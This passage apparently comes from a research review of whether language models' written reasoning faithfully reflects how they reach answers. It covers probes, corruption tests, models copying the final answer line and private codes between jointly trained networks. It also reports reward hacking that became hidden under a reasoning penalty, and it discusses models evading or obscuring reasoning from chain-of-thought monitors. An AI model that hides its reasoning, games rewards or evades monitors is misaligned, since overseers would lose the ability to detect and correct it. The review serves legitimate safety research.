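On MMLU, the probe and the early answer were accurate from the start. On the harder questions, all three methods began near chance. DeepSeek-R1's text then kept pace with its hidden states, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell by only about half, so harder questions don't remove the problem for every model. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could generally identify MMLU answers earlier in larger models.

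One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never dropped below that. In other responses, the reasoning looked genuine. On a question about Python 3, the model first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, then noted the difference, and the text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

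The abstract reports that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the counts are less clear-cut. They made up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the others. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence that the model is undecided, but models also write it when the probe detects no doubt.

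The answer a probe reads may be an initial leaning rather than a decision. The probe learns to predict the model's final answer, and on easy questions an initial leaning predicts it well, even if the model would have changed its answer after finding a problem. But stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens, so the remaining text seldom changed the outcome.

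Editing the text can change the answer even when the text doesn't give the real reason for it. Cox and colleagues found that wrong reasoning can override an answer that a model could reach by itself. A text bottleneck makes this dependence stronger because the reader has only the text to go on. If the writer decided before writing, the answer depends entirely on an argument that the writer composed to support its decision, perhaps from selected facts.

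In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the hidden states of five small models for reasons that the written reasoning leaves out. They split the hidden states into features, each roughly corresponding to a concept, and identified those that were active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other features, but the written reasoning didn't always mention the concepts involved. The researchers kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the model didn't need the text to reach its answer in these cases.

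### Answers the model copies from the text

Reasoning on mathematics benchmarks often ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 26." *The Last Word Often Wins*, cited earlier for its criticism of corruption tests, measured how much of the text's effect comes from that sentence. It gave models a grade-school problem from GSM8K with a complete solution and asked for the answer.

With Qwen2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. With only the closing answer sentence removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Corrupting the first or middle third of the original solutions had almost no effect. The last third therefore mattered mainly because it states the answer, although a standard corruption test would have marked it as the place where the important calculation happens.

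A second experiment varied the steps and the answer sentence separately. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model answered correctly.

| Steps | Answer sentence | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

Both models did far better with wrong steps and a correct last line than with correct steps and a wrong last line. On the pencil sum, given "3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26. The answer is 31", they often answered 31. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

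The effect shrank in larger models. When the steps were correct but the last line was wrong, models with about 7 billion parameters from three families followed the wrong line at least 98% of the time. The rate was 48% for Qwen3-14B, 30% for Phi-4 (also 14 billion) and 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B got 94% of these problems right, compared with 30% when given only the question, so it was evidently using the steps.

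The steps also mattered while the smaller models were writing them. When the author interrupted Qwen2.5-3B as it wrote its own solutions, it gave the right answer 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. The model needed the steps to reach an answer, but once a complete solution was in its context, it mostly took the answer from the last line. A corruption test can therefore underestimate how much early steps contribute, as well as overestimate the contribution of late ones.

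The study recommends three controls: checking how often the model is right from the question alone, recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting the beginning, middle and end separately. These controls also matter for training, because a model can succeed on FRODO's and CASE's training pairs by copying the last number. Ending the pencil reasoning at "38 - 10 =" would at least make the model do the subtraction. Researchers have mostly tried these training methods on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly the range in which copying was strongest, so part of the dependence they report may be copying. The study raises a similar concern about process reward models, which grade individual reasoning steps. If they are trained on which steps affect the answer, they may reward stating the answer too much and working it out too little.

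### Words with private meanings

Private codes were a known problem before written reasoning became common. In one older design, one network selected a few words from a product review, and a second network predicted the rating from those words alone. Researchers hoped that the selected words would explain the prediction. But both networks learned together, with a reward for correct predictions. Yu and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) that the selection itself could then signal the rating. For example, the first network could pick a comma from every bad review and a full stop from every good one.

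Their remedy added a third network that tried to predict the rating from the unselected words, and penalised the first network when that prediction succeeded. Selecting only a comma no longer worked, because the unselected words still contained all the evidence. They also had the first network predict the rating before selecting any words. The selections became more comprehensive and predictions stayed accurate. However, the first network then selects words to match a rating it has already predicted, so the remedy stops the networks from communicating through a code but does not make the selected words an account of how the rating was reached.

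Jacob, Lewis and Andreas studied a similar problem in agents in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021). An instructor wrote commands in English for a strategy game, and an executor turned them into moves. When the two train together to win, their language can drift away from its ordinary meaning. If archers are never useful in a particular game, "build archers" can come to mean "build cavalry" without hurting the agents' performance. The researchers trained the agents on several tasks at once, so that this change in meaning would hurt performance in any task where the two commands need different moves. They proved that this training eliminates drift in a simple family of signalling games, and found that it reduced drift and sped up learning in the strategy game.

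Another remedy is to avoid training the reader jointly with the writer. Creswell and Shanahan trained their modules separately, and the earlier version of Viteri and colleagues' method used a frozen copy of the model to predict answers. A frozen reader can't learn new meanings, although the writer can still learn which odd phrases push that reader towards the right answer. An interpreter is the extreme case of a fixed reader, because the programming language defines the meaning of every instruction.

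Language models' reasoning has shown little sign of such codes so far. Other models could use the text that Viteri and colleagues' trained models wrote, which is evidence against a code. Having another model paraphrase the text before the reader sees it would be a further check. Paraphrasing would break a code that relied on exact wording, but not one that relied on content, such as which of two true facts the text mentions.

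### Sensitivity that follows from the design

Several of the results in favour of text bottlenecks come from destroying the reasoning and watching accuracy fall. When the answer stage can't see the question, this fall is partly built in. If dots replace the reasoning, the answer stage receives the same input every time. On multiple-choice questions whose four options are equally often correct, it can't score above 25%. A model that scored 80% must therefore lose at least 55 points. (If the options stay visible, it may do better by picking the most plausible one.)

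The loss would be the same whether the reasoning contained sound steps, a copy of the question, the bare answer "26" or a private code. A matched model that can still see the question might lose only 5 points, but the difference mainly confirms that the first model can't see the question, which the developers already knew.

Some comparisons avoid this problem. A researcher can compare the effect of deleting a calculation with that of deleting equally long padding from the same text, because the design doesn't determine which deletion will hurt performance more. It is also more informative to check whether the new answer follows from an edit than to count changed answers. If a calculation is edited to read "3 x 12 = 38", an answer of 28 is evidence that the model used the altered number, provided that the text doesn't already state 28. Neither method shows why the writer produced the reasoning.

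### Editing the text can change how the model uses it

Sensitivity tests can also err in the opposite direction. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, a task it may be able to do without writing the steps. They put 256 solutions into the same format, changed one number at a time, and looked at what the model wrote next. For 111 + 435, for example, they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". If the model uses the written number, it should continue with 641, while 541 means it got the sum some other way.

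On average, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final total into its answer, it gave the edited total about half the time and the original total otherwise.

The researchers then let the model continue freely after an edit and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them, carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%, reasoned with it but still gave the right answer in 13.3%, and added steps that made it look deliberate in 10%. For 252 + 175, the researchers had changed 100 to 500, and the model continued with "252 + 500 - 325" to get the correct answer, 427. That step makes sense only if the model already had 427 or some other way to reach it.

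The large number of corrections suggests that the model often detects the edit. To test whether it then relies less on the edited number, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other problems and forced it to use those weights when it read an edited step.

| Attention weights while reading the edited step | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| From problems with similar edits | 14.7% |
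| From unedited problems | 73.3% |

Replacing the model's attention weights with those from ordinary runs made it follow the edit more than three times as often. The replacement doesn't by itself explain the rise, because weights from edited problems had no such effect. The model apparently uses this step in normal runs but relies on it less when something looks wrong. An ordinary corruption test would then underestimate how much the model uses its reasoning when that reasoning is left unedited.

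The attention experiment covers only one step in one kind of sum, and forcing a model to use attention weights from another problem could itself change how the model works. But the experiment makes it more plausible that a model could satisfy CSR's loss just by detecting edits.

### Penalties on what the text says

A developer who reads a model's reasoning for signs of cheating may be tempted to train those signs away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did so by accident, when a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts (reward hacking) also applied to its written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

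During the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

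Other training objectives share this risk to the extent that they score the text itself. Counterfactual Simulation Training scores it most directly, since a simulator must predict the model's behaviour from it. It rewards admitting an influence, whereas Google's penalty encouraged hiding one, but it still trains the model to write whatever scores well with a particular simulator. FRODO's first stage trains the model to prefer reasoning labelled correct over reasoning labelled bad. Massoli and colleagues' compression method penalises every token, so the model earns a higher reward by leaving out an influence that doesn't help with the answer. CSR applies its loss only to the answer, and CASE does the same in three of its four training sets, which puts less direct pressure on the wording.

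The same problem could affect plans. Using a checker's verdict as a training reward could teach an agent to write plans that pass the check, whereas blocking a harmful plan before the agent acts doesn't change the model. A text bottleneck gives only partial protection. The planner would still have to convey the forbidden step to the executor in some form, but the two could learn a harmless-sounding phrase for it. Some models may also be good at controlling what their reasoning reveals. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, still scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability.

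### Tasks too hard to do without writing

If a task needs more steps than a model can hold in its hidden states, the model has to do some of the work in the text, so it can't settle on an answer before writing. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that computes it, and expect the most harmful behaviour to need the second kind. When they made bad behaviour harder to carry out, models exposed it in their reasoning. Models could learn to obscure it, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

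Some of the results above support this. DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its hidden states on graduate-level questions, and Qwen2.5-3B could rarely answer a mathematics problem after only one step of its own solution.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the margin by which a model prefers the right answer to the next best one. They then corrupted a reasoning step, deleted everything after it, and recorded the percentage by which the margin fell. On GSM8K, the margin fell by over 96% for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Some of that fall may come from deleting a final line that stated the result, as *The Last Word Often Wins* would predict.

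On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the margin fell by 84% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek-Coder. For Gemma 2 9B, it grew by 52.5%, even though the model answered 99% of the puzzles correctly. One model may need to write out steps for a task that another of similar size can do without them, so developers can't tell from the task alone whether the argument applies.

Even when a model needs to write to reach an answer, the text may not give the real reason for that answer. The model may need the extra tokens rather than the meaning of the words, since DeepSeek V3 also gained accuracy from meaningless dots. The filler test would help distinguish these two possibilities. Text that the model needs may also leave out some influences on the answer, as the thyroid cases showed.

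Kang and colleagues add that a hard task usually consists of easy steps. A model that can't solve the whole task without writing may still work out a single step without writing, then write its justification afterwards. An auditor would then learn little from the text about why the model took that step, even though the answer depends on the full written solution.

Models also need to write out their work on fewer tasks as they improve, and design choices can reduce that need further. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", the kind of looping found in Ouro. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers say that Astra reasons less in visible text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist,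 urged developers to consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of written reasoning. A developer relying on task difficulty would have to repeat the truncation and filler tests for each new model, because a task that forced the previous model to write out its work may no longer do so.
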